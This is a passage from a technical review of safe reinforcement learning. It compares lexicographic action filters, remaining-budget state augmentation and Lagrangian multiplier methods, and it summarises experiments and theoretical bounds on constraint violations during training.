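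The excess can grow with the number of decisions. The robot may be able to save time by scraping along a wall, at one collision per step, and still be free to steer away at any step. The safety value of scraping for one more step is then always −1, so the threshold never blocks it. Over 200 steps, the robot could have 200 collisions on a budget of 5.

Li and Czarnecki warn that, with the original threshold method, a policy can pass the threshold in every state and still miss it overall, even if another policy would have met it everywhere. They consider the method suitable only for tasks that tolerate small local imperfections.

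The problem has been known since at least 2011, when, according to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and colleagues showed that thresholded Q-learning fails if the constrained objective collects rewards or costs along the way, because it cannot account for what the agent has already received. The method worked in their tests when the constrained reward came only at the end of the episode. Collisions add up during a crossing, so this failure directly concerns safety.

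### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The obvious repair is to compare each action with what is left of the budget. Let z be the remaining budget, which starts at d and falls with every collision:

z_0 = d,  z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

P(s, z) = { a : Q_S(s, a) ≥ −z }

After the first shortcut, z is 1, so the filter blocks the second. If the robot can cross within the budget and its actions have predictable results, the total can no longer exceed d, because every permitted action leaves a way to finish within the budget.

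The agent also needs z in its state when it learns reward values. Reaching the halfway point with 5 collisions left is worth more than reaching it with 1 left, and the agent must be able to distinguish the two to plan how to use its collision budget. Tercan and Prabhu suggest researching this kind of state augmentation for lexicographic problems.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) developed the idea without a filter in *Sauté RL*. Their method adds z to the state and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty of −n at every step where z is below zero. Any standard learning algorithm can then train the policy. They prove that if n is infinite, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that its expected total penalty is finite. In practice n has to be finite, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

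Each method was trained five times, and the resulting policies were run for 100 episodes. In a task that required swinging a pendulum upright with a budget of 30, Sauté versions of three standard algorithms kept every test episode within the budget, but the Lagrangian versions did not. In the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few Sauté episodes still exceeded the budget. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violating episodes in a double-pendulum task, but some violations returned at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

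An infinite penalty is stricter than the filter with a remaining budget, and the difference matters when results are uncertain. Suppose a route causes either 0 or 10 collisions, with equal probability. Its expected cost is 5, so the filter permits it on a full budget of 5. After an unlucky outcome, the robot has had 10 collisions and drives as safely as it can. After a lucky one, it still has its full budget and may take a second route of the same kind. The expected total is

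½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5,

which is again over the limit. Sauté RL with an infinite penalty would refuse the first route, because it might cost 10. It would also refuse a route with a one-in-a-million chance of 6 collisions, and Sootla and colleagues concede that this can be too restrictive.

The main drawback is a larger state space. With a budget of 5 collisions, each position in the room becomes seven states, one for each number of collisions remaining, from 5 to 0, and one for an exceeded budget. A neural network needs one extra input per constraint. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method may need less experience to learn.

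Adding z increases what a filter must learn by less than these numbers suggest. The safest way to continue from a position doesn't depend on how many collisions came before, so all seven states can share the same safety values, and only the reward values need z. Sauté RL has no separate safety values, so it has to learn the consequences of exceeding the limit from a penalty it receives only after exceeding it. Sootla and colleagues state that the method does not address violations during training.

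Leaving z out while keeping the penalty can also hurt performance, as it did in the double-pendulum task, where the agent left much of its budget unused. The omission did little harm in the swing-up task, where every test episode started from nearly the same position and used its budget in a similar way. Including z also lets a designer change the budget without retraining. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than agents trained only on a budget of 60.

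The idea is still in development. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies it to tasks that never end, where the agent maximises average reward.

### How slack adds up

A slack filter has no budget at all. It limits how much safety the agent gives up in each state, and the agent can give up that amount again at the next step. Skalse and colleagues prove a bound on the eventual result. Once the values have been learned, the discounted cost of the policy exceeds the lowest achievable cost by at most

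δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ).

With a slack δ of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 10.

A policy can reach this bound. Their example has one state and two actions, one of which is worse by exactly δ. For the robot, this could be a choice between an open lane and a lane close to the wall, where each step has a 10% chance of a collision. The slack permits the lane by the wall every time. If the robot always takes it, the expected undiscounted total over a 200-step crossing is 20 collisions, twice a limit of 10, compared with none in the open lane.

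To keep the extra cost to one collision in 200 steps, the designer would need a slack of 0.005, which is so small that estimation errors would often determine which actions pass the filter. The bound is also relative to the safest possible policy, not the limit, so if even the safest crossing has a discounted cost of 2, the bound allows a cost of 12. The bound applies only to the end of training.

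Li and Czarnecki give the same guarantee for their slack filter, but not for a fixed threshold. A similar calculation gives a bound for a fixed threshold if the cost is never negative. With a threshold of −0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, each permitted action adds at most 0.3 to the lowest achievable cost, so the discounted excess is at most 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30. This bound is a hundred times the threshold's size, so it offers little protection.

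### When the robot does not continue safely

In both examples with the wall, the safety value of scraping for one more step is −1 only if the robot steers away afterwards. Q-learning calculates this value as if it will, but the filter then lets the robot scrape again, and it never steers away.

The problem remains even if the first crash ends the episode, so that there is no earlier cost to ignore. If each step carries a 1% risk of a crash and the robot could always drive safely afterwards, a threshold of −0.05 allows that risk at every step. Over 200 steps, the probability of a crash is 87%.

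SARSA avoids the false assumption by learning from the agent's actual next action, and Expected SARSA avoids it by averaging over the actions the agent might take. Once their values are accurate, the value at the start of an episode is the negative of the expected cost of the whole crossing. A robot whose first action passes a threshold of −5 therefore meets a limit of 5 on average.

In the room with two shortcuts, SARSA prevents the violation but makes the robot use its budget badly. At the halfway point, the second shortcut still passes with a value of −5, so the robot will take it. The first shortcut now has a value of −9 and fails. The robot therefore skips the first shortcut, which would save 30 seconds, and takes the second, which saves only 10.

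The Space Traders task, where at least 88% of missions must succeed, has the same structure. On the return leg, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, so it passes. If the agent evaluates the outward leg assuming it will return by the perfectly reliable route, the direct route out also appears to succeed 90% of the time and passes too, but the real success rate for the mission is 81%. If the agent instead assumes the return route it will actually take, it has to travel out indirectly. That plan meets the threshold but is slower than the best one. Ding and colleagues study such effects of local decision-making and avoid them with an agent that chooses among complete plans.

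SARSA values may also fail to settle. Suppose the robot's state does not include the time. While the robot keeps scraping the wall, the value of scraping falls towards −100 (with a discount factor of 0.99), and the filter blocks scraping. Once the robot stops scraping, one more scrape incurs a penalty of only 1, so the value rises to −1 and the filter permits scraping again. Tercan and Prabhu tried a SARSA version of the threshold method and found that its policy oscillated constantly. They explain that SARSA's convergence proof requires an agent that eventually always takes the highest-valued action, whereas a thresholded agent often takes a different one by design.

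SARSA does not help a slack filter in the two-lane example. It lowers the value of both lanes by the same amount to reflect the robot's later behaviour, so the difference between them stays at 0.1. Skalse and colleagues' bound accordingly covers Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA.

### Tercan and Prabhu's maze

Some failures of thresholded Q-learning concern reaching a goal more than avoiding harm. In Tercan and Prabhu's maze, where reaching the exit ranks above avoiding bad tiles, discounting lowers the value of every action except the final step below the threshold, so the agent takes the direct two-step route across a bad tile instead of the clean four-step route. If the exit is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the first step is worth 0.99 on the direct route and about 0.97 on the clean one.

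Adding a slack doesn't solve this. To permit the clean route, the slack must be at least 0.0197, the difference in value between the two first steps. But next to the exit, bumping into the wall is worth only 0.01 less than leaving the maze, so the same slack also permits that. Since the second objective gives the agent no reason to leave, it may stay there forever. A single slack can permit the clean route and still force the agent to leave only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, far lower than designers normally use.

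A longer maze has four rows of bad tiles, and the rows nearest the start and the exit are the worst. Avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A sensible agent might avoid the two worst rows and cross the milder ones, but no single threshold or slack produces this behaviour. A threshold low enough to permit the first detour also permits all the later ones. The detour nearest the exit gives up the most value, so a slack large enough to permit it also permits all the earlier ones.

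The agent that waits beside the exit harms nobody, but the one that crosses the bad tile may do damage. This can happen only because the designer ranked reaching the exit above avoiding bad tiles. If a robot's designer ranks avoiding collisions first, discounting doesn't cause this problem, because a route without collisions has a safety value of 0 at any distance.

### Limiting the whole episode instead

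A Lagrangian method constrains J_C, which includes every collision from the first step to the last, so it cannot count the same budget twice. In the room with two shortcuts, taking both averages 9 collisions, so λ rises until the policy gives up the second shortcut, which saves only 2 seconds per collision compared with 7.5 for the first. When λ settles at 2, the policy can use the second shortcut in one crossing out of five and average exactly 5 collisions.

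| Method | Shortcuts taken | Collisions | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with Q-learning values | Both | 9 | 40 |
| Threshold with SARSA values | Second | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold on the remaining budget | First | 4 | 30 |
| Lagrangian method, after λ settles | First always, second in one crossing out of five | 5 on average | 32 |

The Lagrangian policy saves the most time among the policies that meet the limit on average. But one crossing in five has 9 collisions, as many as with the faulty filter.

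Sootla and colleagues observed such uneven results in their double-pendulum task. The Lagrangian policies met the limit on average, but they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and some episodes had about as much safety cost as those of an unconstrained agent. A PID-controlled multiplier made training steadier but led to similar final results. Their Safety Gym comparison is weaker evidence because they set the limit at the average cost of an unconstrained agent, which required little change in the Lagrangian agent's behaviour.

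A limit on average cost can also allow a dangerous action in a state the robot rarely reaches. With accurate safety values, a threshold of −0.3 blocks an action with an expected cost of 0.6 in every state that has an acceptable alternative, even if the robot rarely collides elsewhere.

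## What do experiments comparing the two approaches show?

In the most direct experiment, which compares agents after training, neither lexicographic filtering nor a Lagrangian method consistently does better. Filters do better in experiments that count violations during training, but the filters tested are closely related to lexicographic filtering rather than the same method, and they had already learned about danger from data collected before the count began.

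### Lexicographic Q-learning against RCPO

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithm LDQN with three methods for constrained reinforcement learning. LDQN is a deep Q-network that filters actions by their safety values, with a small slack, and then chooses among the remaining actions by reward. The first of the three methods, RCPO, is the primal-dual method of Tessler and colleagues. The second, AproPO, searches for a policy whose expected reward and expected cost both fall within chosen ranges. The third, a value-at-risk actor-critic, limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a given amount.

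They trained each method ten times on each of three simulated tasks.

| Task | Source of cost | RCPO's cost limit | LDQN | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Cart leaves a safe region | 10 | Quite safe, most reward of the safer methods | Quite safe, less reward |
| GridNav | Agent enters an unsafe square | 5 | Safest, but no reward | Less safe, little reward |
| Intersection | Car collides | 1 | Cost close to a random agent's | Cost close to a random agent's, relatively high reward |

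In CartSafe, the agent moves a cart that carries a pole, and earns more reward the higher the pole is. LDQN earned about as much as agents trained without a constraint. Only the value-at-risk method had difficulty keeping the agent safe. However, plots of the finished policies show that LDQN's cart sometimes left the safe region, while some of RCPO's runs were needlessly cautious and others also left the region. The task allows a high reward without ever leaving the region, so neither method reliably found the best policy.

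In GridNav, the agent has to reach a goal on a large grid, and a random push moves it in 10% of time steps. LDQN mostly stayed around its starting square. This may well be the correct solution to the lexicographic problem, because any walk past unsafe squares carries some risk. LDQN's slack was 5% of the best safety value. If staying near the start has an expected cost of 0.1, for example, the slack is 0.005, and the filter blocks every step towards the goal that raises the expected cost by more than that.

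RCPO's limit allowed it to enter an average of five unsafe squares per episode, but it wandered around the grid and only sometimes reached the goal. The value-at-risk method was about as safe and earned a fairly high reward, so RCPO's safety does not explain its low reward. Two gradient-based lexicographic methods, which use Lagrange multipliers internally, matched RCPO's safety and earned the highest rewards. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

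In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic, earning a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and incurring a cost of 1 per collision. No method collided noticeably less than an agent acting at random, but all of them learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues regard this as a graceful failure, because their agents improved on the second objective when the first was too hard. For a designer who ranked safety first, it is a poor outcome, since the car gets better at crossing without crashing less. RCPO's limit may also have been too loose to have any effect. If an episode ended at the first collision, its cost could never exceed 1 and the multiplier would never rise.

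These results show little about violations during training. Skalse and colleagues plot average cost against time steps but give no running totals, and they discuss learning speed only in general terms. LDQN also took a random, unfiltered action in 5% of steps throughout training, which is consistent with their warning that they promise safety only for the final policy.

Even complete totals would be hard to interpret, because RCPO only had to stay within its limit, while LDQN had to be as safe as possible. The learning algorithms also differed. LDQN learned from a store of 100,000 past steps, as deep Q-networks do, so an advantage in learning speed could come from the base algorithm rather than the filter. The experiment also doesn't test PID control, because RCPO uses a plain multiplier.

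Skalse and colleagues also raised LDQN's slack, the filter's main setting, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 in CartSafe. Performance changed only gradually, so a designer who gets the slack somewhat wrong loses little, at least in that task.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, counted violations throughout training and compared a filter with several Lagrangian methods. Their agent has a task policy, which only maximises reward, and a recovery policy, which only minimises risk. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. At each time step:

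1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the action's risk.
3. If the risk is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the action.
4. If not, the recovery policy chooses an action instead.

A lexicographic filter would compare all permitted actions and take the most rewarding one. Recovery RL instead checks a single proposed action and, if it fails the check, ignores reward for that step. Checking only one action makes the method practical when actions are continuous.

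Recovery RL also avoids two problems that a filter can have even when its safety values are accurate. Its critic learns the risk of what the agent will actually do next, as SARSA does, so its estimates don't rely on the agent behaving more safely later. The first violation also ends the episode, so the agent cannot use the same budget twice.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy's proposed action, the result is relabelled so that the task policy learns as if its own action had produced it. The task policy can then learn that some actions make no progress. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

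Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In four, the agent steered through obstacles or a maze, and in the other two, a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. They also trained a real surgical robot to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles, with three runs per method. In simulation, the baselines included RCPO, a fixed penalty and a plain Lagrangian method. All methods used the same base learning algorithm, and all the Lagrangian ones used the same safety critic as Recovery RL, so this comparison is much better controlled than the one between LDQN and RCPO.

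The headline result is that Recovery RL traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the real robot. These figures compare the following ratio, using totals accumulated over training:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

A success-to-violation ratio 2 to 20 times higher doesn't mean that Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times fewer violations, because the ratio also depends on the number of successes. The ratio is calculated after adding one to each count, so an agent with 99 successes and 9 violations has a ratio of 10, while one with 49 successes and the same number of violations has a ratio of 5.

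Recovery RL also did better on the separate totals, which Thananjeyan and colleagues show as curves, though by a smaller margin. It was among the safest methods in every simulated task. In the basic block task, the version that plans its recovery with a learned model of the environment had the fewest violations and the most successes. Any method that had fewer violations than Recovery RL also succeeded less often. On the real robot, Recovery RL was generally safer and more successful than the plain Lagrangian method.

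Recovery without a learned model did much worse in the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. The quality of the fallback therefore matters as much here as in Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's pole-balancing experiment, where most actions came from the rule for unmet constraints.

The plain Lagrangian baseline was stronger than the textbook version in two ways. First, its multiplier was updated using the critic's predicted risk instead of measured violations, so it could rise before any violation occurred. The lower bound of λ*/α on measured violations doesn't apply to such a multiplier. Second, Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the multiplier's starting value heavily for each task, choosing values from 10 to 5,000 in simulation. A baseline that starts near the right multiplier overshoots less, so PID control might have helped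 it less than usual, but they did not test a PID-controlled multiplier.

### What the advance data contributed

Before training, Recovery RL and the Lagrangian baselines received recorded examples of violations. In most tasks, these came from simple controllers built to steer the agent into the nearest obstacle. The table gives the size of these data sets. It leaves out the two simplest navigation tasks, where Recovery RL hardly ever violated the constraint.

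| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Furthest certain violation the filter blocks | Violations with the recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 2 steps ahead | 86% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 6 steps ahead | 98% |
| Block extraction with a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 8 steps ahead | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 5 steps ahead | 58% |
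| Real robot | 6,000 | 649 | 5 steps ahead | 0% |

Recovery RL performed much worse without this preparation. Stopping the critic and the recovery policy from learning during training reduced performance far less. In block extraction, Recovery RL needed at least 1,000 recorded steps to perform well. If those 1,000 steps had the same mix as the full set, about 18 of them contained a violation.

The reported totals exclude violations in the data collected before training. This hardly matters in a simulator. On a real robot, the 649 recorded steps with a collision are also harmful, although a human can supervise the data collection and keep the robot slow. All methods with a safety critic started from the same data, so the comparison among them is fair. But a designer without such data cannot expect the same advantage from a filter.

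The fourth column follows from the published discount factors and thresholds. In the maze, the discount factor is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15, so the filter blocks an action when a collision is certain in two steps (a risk value of 0.5² = 0.25) but allows it when the collision is three steps away (0.125). The recovery policy then has two steps to avoid the collision. This short warning may explain why the recovery policy was already in control during most of the maze violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues count such late detections as failures of the recovery policy, not of the critic.

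Timing cannot fully explain the violations, because the filter had a six-step lookahead in block extraction and 98% of violations still occurred during recovery. On the real robot, by contrast, the critic had not detected the danger before any of the violations, so a better recovery policy would have prevented none of them.

### Learning about danger in an easier task

A Lagrangian method can also include a filter. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces one such method, SQRL, for agents that practise where failures are acceptable before they learn a riskier task. In the practice phase, the agent trains a policy and a safety critic, which estimates the risk of each action. In the second phase, it samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and picks among the rest according to the policy's probabilities.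 If none passes, it takes the least risky one. SQRL also uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to propose safer actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and counted failures in the second phase:

- An agent crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits or walked around them. It fell in about 1% of the time.
- A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while an agent with no safety critic fell about three times as often.
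- A robot hand learned to turn a cube further than it had in practice. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the agent without a critic performed the task better.

The second phase lasted 500,000 steps and no episode was longer than 500 steps, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5% refers to episodes, the running robot still fell at least 50 times, and the agent without a critic fell at least 150 times.

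That agent had no constraint, so these figures do not compare a filter with a Lagrangian method. The baseline closest to a Lagrangian method subtracts the critic's risk estimate, scaled by a multiplier, while it learns reward values. Srinivasan and colleagues report no failure rate for it. The counts also exclude the practice phase, which lasted 50,000 steps for the lava task, 500,000 for the running robot and a million for the cube. Every method went through the same practice, so this doesn't favour SQRL, but the results apply only where safe practice is possible.

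SQRL's critic at first predicted failure for most actions, so the filter would have rejected many safe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues worked around this by calculating the critic's learning targets with actions from the unfiltered policy. The filter was still too cautious in the cube task, which explains the lower performance. In the lava task, the threshold controlled caution as intended. With an allowed risk of 5%, the agent walked around the pits, and with 20% it took the bridge.

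Thananjeyan and colleagues included SQRL in their own experiments, in a form identical to their plain Lagrangian baseline except for the filter. Comparing the two is the cleanest available test of what a filter adds, but they show the results only as curves and do not discuss how the two results differ.

### A filter trained on recorded driving

Of these relatives, the method of Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, chooses actions most like a lexicographic filter. It takes the most rewarding permitted action, and it restricts the maximum in the reward target to permitted actions as well. In their highway simulator, the agent decides whether to stay in its lane or move left or right, and tries to drive close to a desired speed. It has to follow three rules:

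- A planner rules out unsafe lane changes.
- The car must keep right when there is enough space.
- The car may change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. The agent learns to predict the number of lane changes to come, so this is the only rule that uses a learned value.

If the rules conflict, safety comes first.

Only the filtered agent followed all the rules at every time step, and it also drove fast. The other agents either drove slowly or broke the rules often, and their results varied widely between the ten training runs. Kalweit and colleagues report that violations differed by orders of magnitude.

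The violation counts come from tests after training, so they do not show that filtering causes fewer violations during learning. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps of random driving, so none of them drove during training. The counts also cover only the lane-change and keep-right rules, because Kalweit and colleagues let the planner block unsafe lane changes for the baselines too.

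The "Lagrangian" baseline also did not adjust its multipliers. It added fixed-weight penalties for forbidden actions to the network's training error. Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of weights and kept the one with the fewest violations among those whose agents still changed lanes. The experiment therefore compares filtering to fixed penalties.

Its most useful result concerns two versions of the filter. In one, the agent learned reward values without any restriction and applied the filter only when it chose an action. This agent never changed lanes in any training run. The problem is the same as with the narrow gap beside the table, where an agent heads for rewards that the filter will later block.

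Restricting the maximum also sped up learning in small test problems with tempting but unsafe branches. Kalweit and colleagues compared it with an unlimited penalty for entering unsafe states. The filtered agent needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy with one unsafe branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten. But the filter was given the unsafe states in advance, so a robot that has to learn its safety values by colliding would not get the full benefit.

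### Comparisons since 2025

More recent benchmarks include better Lagrangian methods. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks in which agents see through a camera, a PID-controlled multiplier consistently met the cost limits and usually beat the other methods. The plain multiplier kept costs close to the limit but fluctuated too much to meet it reliably. PID control did better here than Spoor and colleagues found, which fits the view that their controller gains were too small. A version of Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, exceeded the limit in several tasks. Zhang and colleagues, however, consider PID control prone to oscillation and frequent violations when its parameters don't suit the task.

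Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each method exceeded the cost budget throughout training. They compared two Lagrangian methods with P3O, which relies on a penalty, and FOCOPS, another constrained learning algorithm. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods in five of eight tasks, but it had the largest cumulative violation in all but one. In a task where a simulated humanoid must limit its speed, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the entire budget. Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget during training in that task, but all were within it at the end.

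*HASARD* and the cumulative results of Tomilin and colleagues show that Lagrangian methods can have fewer violations than some alternatives. Neither includes an action filter, so they don't show how PID control compares with lexicographic filtering. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, a primal-dual Lagrangian method violated its constraint significantly during training, while CPO and RL-SGF, which constrain each policy update, stayed safe. CPO and RL-SGF also recovered much faster from an unsafe starting policy.

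In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent decides how long to wait between control signals, and a safeguard overrides it when a check one step ahead predicts a violation. The Lagrangian baseline replaces the safeguard with an adjustable penalty based on the same check. The baseline's best saved models had violation rates of up to 35.4% on a simulated quadrotor, and the final model reached 59.4%. On a pendulum, the final models averaged 43.5%, with a spread of 48.6 percentage points, so some runs must have been far less safe than others.

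The agent with the safeguard had no such violations, by construction. The safeguard's check does not use a learned safety value, so it avoids the main weakness of lexicographic filtering. The violation rates are also for saved models and don't cover everything that happened during training. Still, the experiment shows that a multiplier can fail to enforce a rule that an override enforces easily, even when both use the same information.

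The table below covers the experiments that include some kind of filter or override.

| Study | Filter | Lagrangian baseline | Prior data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, 2022 | Lexicographic, with learned safety values | RCPO | None reported | Average cost and reward | Both quite safe in CartSafe; filter safer in GridNav but without reward; no clear difference in cost in Intersection |
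| Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020 | Threshold on learned risk, with a recovery policy | RCPO and a tuned plain multiplier | 6,000 to 20,000 recorded steps, shared with these baselines | Successes and violations throughout training | Success-to-violation ratio 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, 3 times on a real robot |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020 | Threshold on learned risk, plus a multiplier | Risk penalty scaled by a multiplier | 50,000 to 1 million practice steps, for all methods | Failures while learning a second task | Failure rates of about 1% and 5% in two tasks; no stated rate for the Lagrangian baseline |
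| Kalweit and colleagues, 2020 | Planner, traffic rule and one learned value | Fixed penalty weights | 500,000 recorded steps, for all methods | Rule violations after training | None with the filter; baselines slow or often in violation |
| *Learning When to Act*, 2026 | One-step safety check, not a learned value | Deep Q-network with an adjustable multiplier | Same safety check for both methods | Violation rates of saved models | Zero with the override; up to 35.4% for the baseline's best models |

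## What can be proved about violations during learning?

An agent that starts with no information about which actions are unsafe cannot avoid every violation. For problems small enough to store in a table, researchers have proved limits on the total violations during training for several methods, some of them Lagrangian. The main theorem for lexicographic filtering covers only the policy the agent eventually reaches.

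### Why some violations are unavoidable

Suppose the robot has two buttons, one of which drives it into a wall, and it has no information about which. The bad button is on the left in one version of the room and on the right in the other. Before its first press the robot has observed nothing, so it presses the left button with the same probability p in both versions. Its probability of hitting the wall on that press is p in the first version and 1 − p in the second, which averages 1/2 for any learning algorithm.

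The problem remains under a limit d on expected cost if d is below 1/2. The first policy exceeds the limit by at least p − d in one version and by at least 1 − p − d in the other, so the average excess is at least 1/2 − d. If the room has 500 states like this, and the result in one gives no information about the others, the robot will have 250 collisions on average from its first visits alone. This applies equally to Lagrangian methods and filters, because neither a multiplier nor a threshold contains any information about the buttons.

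Müller and colleagues make the same point about CMDPs in general. Without further assumptions, an agent cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

A known safe policy is enough to avoid violations of an average limit. Suppose the robot has a policy that averages 5 collisions per crossing, the limit is 10, and no crossing can have more than 200. Before each crossing, the robot could pick an experimental policy with probability q and the safe one otherwise. Its expected cost is then at most

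5(1 − q) + 200q,

which stays within the limit if q is at most 5/195, or one crossing in 39. The training violation total is zero, but learning is slow, and an experimental crossing can still have 200 collisions.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) reviews methods based on a similar idea, called conservative exploration. The agent builds up a budget by running a known policy, then uses that budget to explore. With high probability, its performance never falls more than a set amount below that of the known policy. Efroni and colleagues consider these methods too cautious to perform well in practice. A version for constrained problems also needs to know in advance how actions change the state.

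### What a bound on total violations means

Without a known safe policy, an agent can still aim for a violation total that grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, so that the average violation per episode goes to zero. Proofs usually also bound the reward regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit, because a robot could avoid violations by never moving.

Many of these bounds grow in proportion to √K, so four times as many episodes double the total violation and halve the average per episode. A rough calculation shows why a general guarantee can't do much better. Suppose that, on average, one action exactly meets the limit and another exceeds it by 1/√K. Distinguishing two averages that differ by ε takes about 1/ε² tries, which is K here, so the agent is still unsure which action is worse at the end of training. If it picks the worse action about half the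 time, the total violation is about √K/2. When the differences are larger, the agent can learn faster and violate less.

Efroni and colleagues reached this rate with optimistic planning, which uses no Lagrange multiplier. Before each episode, their algorithm does the following:

1. Count how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and average the observed rewards, costs and next states.
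2. Put a range of plausible values around each average. After n tries, the width of the range is roughly proportional to 1/√n.
3. Assume the lowest plausible costs and the most favourable plausible rewards and transitions, and find the most rewarding policy that would then meet the limit.

The chosen policy meets the limit under the assumed costs, so its true cost can exceed the limit only by the error in the estimates. The widths bound that error, and over n tries of one action they add up to less than a multiple of 2√n:

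1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n < 2√n.

This bound applies only to positive excesses, so a cautious episode cannot cancel a dangerous one. But unlike a pessimistic critic, the algorithm is designed to try policies that might turn out to be unsafe.

The main term of the bound is H²√(SNK), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and N the largest number of states that can follow an action. A second term does not grow with K. For example, a robot might learn to cross a small room with 100 positions, 4 actions and up to 5 possible next positions per action, where each crossing is an episode of 20 steps. A crossing can have at most 20 collisions, so the total over K crossings can never exceed 20K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below this maximum only after about 490,000 crossings. The true number of violations may be far smaller, but the theorem does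 not guarantee it.

Step 3 is also computationally demanding because it solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) with around 800,000 variables for this room. Efroni and colleagues also give a version with about 8,000 variables, but its second term is much larger.

### Bounds that a swinging policy can satisfy

Lagrangian methods avoid the linear program. Efroni and colleagues proved √K bounds for two of them, but only for weak regret, in which cautious episodes cancel dangerous ones. The multiplier update shows how such a bound arises. Because the update never lets λ fall below zero,

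λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + α (J_C(π_k) − d).

Adding this up over K episodes gives

Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / α.

If λ stays below some maximum and the step size α is proportional to 1/√K, the right-hand side of the inequality grows in proportion to √K. The inequality still holds if the cost swings around the limit forever and λ rises and falls with it, but the training violation total then grows in proportion to K. Efroni and colleagues believe that the weaker guarantee comes from the methods themselves rather than from their analysis.

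The structure of a CMDP makes lasting swings likely. Expected reward and cost are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the Lagrangian has no curvature in these frequencies. In the mass-on-a-spring description, curvature provided the friction.

In 2024, Müller and colleagues observed such swings in randomly generated problems with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. The plain primal-dual method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A larger step size made the swings faster but no smaller. The plain method still had lower weak regret than a damped version that settled at the limit.

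### Proofs without cancellation

Müller and colleagues proved a √K bound without cancellation for a Lagrangian method in 2023, but the method was slow to compute. A year later, Müller and colleagues obtained a weaker bound for a much faster one. It rewards the policy for staying random, which adds curvature, and it lets the multiplier leak:

λ ← (1 − ητ) λ + η (J_C(π_k) − d), kept between 0 and λ_max.

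Here η is the step size and τ controls both the leak and the reward for randomness. The leak and the reward both damp the swings, but they also move the point where the method settles. A leaking multiplier holds steady only when the cost exceeds the limit by τλ. In the earlier one-variable example, with a limit of 1, a leak of τ = 0.1 would make the cost settle at 1.27.

The leak therefore has to be smaller in longer runs. The theorem sets τ to K^(−1/7), which is still 0.14 for a run of a million episodes. The resulting bound on total violations grows like K^0.93, so halving the average violation it allows takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. With a √K bound, it would take four times as many. Müller and colleagues got better results in their simulations than the theorem suggests, using settings they chose by experiment.

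*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) proves a √K bound using a multiplier that jumps between two values. The multiplier is zero if an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and (H + 1)/ρ if not, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit. If a crossing takes 200 steps and the safest policy averages 2 collisions against a limit of 10, the higher value is 201/8, or about 25. Because this multiplier doesn't climb gradually, the earlier lower bound of λ*/α doesn't apply.

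The size of the jump prevents cancellation. With rewards of at most 1 per step, a multiplier of H/ρ is enough to cancel anything a policy can gain by breaking the limit, and the extra 1/ρ makes each unit of violation a net loss. Apart from estimation errors, no unsafe policy can then score better than the best safe one, so there are no gains to offset the losses. The policy is trained by an algorithm whose total loss grows like √K even if the penalties change arbitrarily between episodes, so the violations can grow no faster.

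| Method | Can cautious episodes cancel violations? | Growth of the violation bound | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planning, Efroni and colleagues | No | √K | Some policy meets the limit |
| Lagrangian methods, Efroni and colleagues | Yes | √K | Some policy meets it with room to spare |
| Leaking multiplier, Müller and colleagues | No | K^0.93 | Room to spare; the theorem's settings depend on the margin |
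| Jumping multiplier, Stradi and colleagues | No | √K | Room to spare; the margin ρ is an input |

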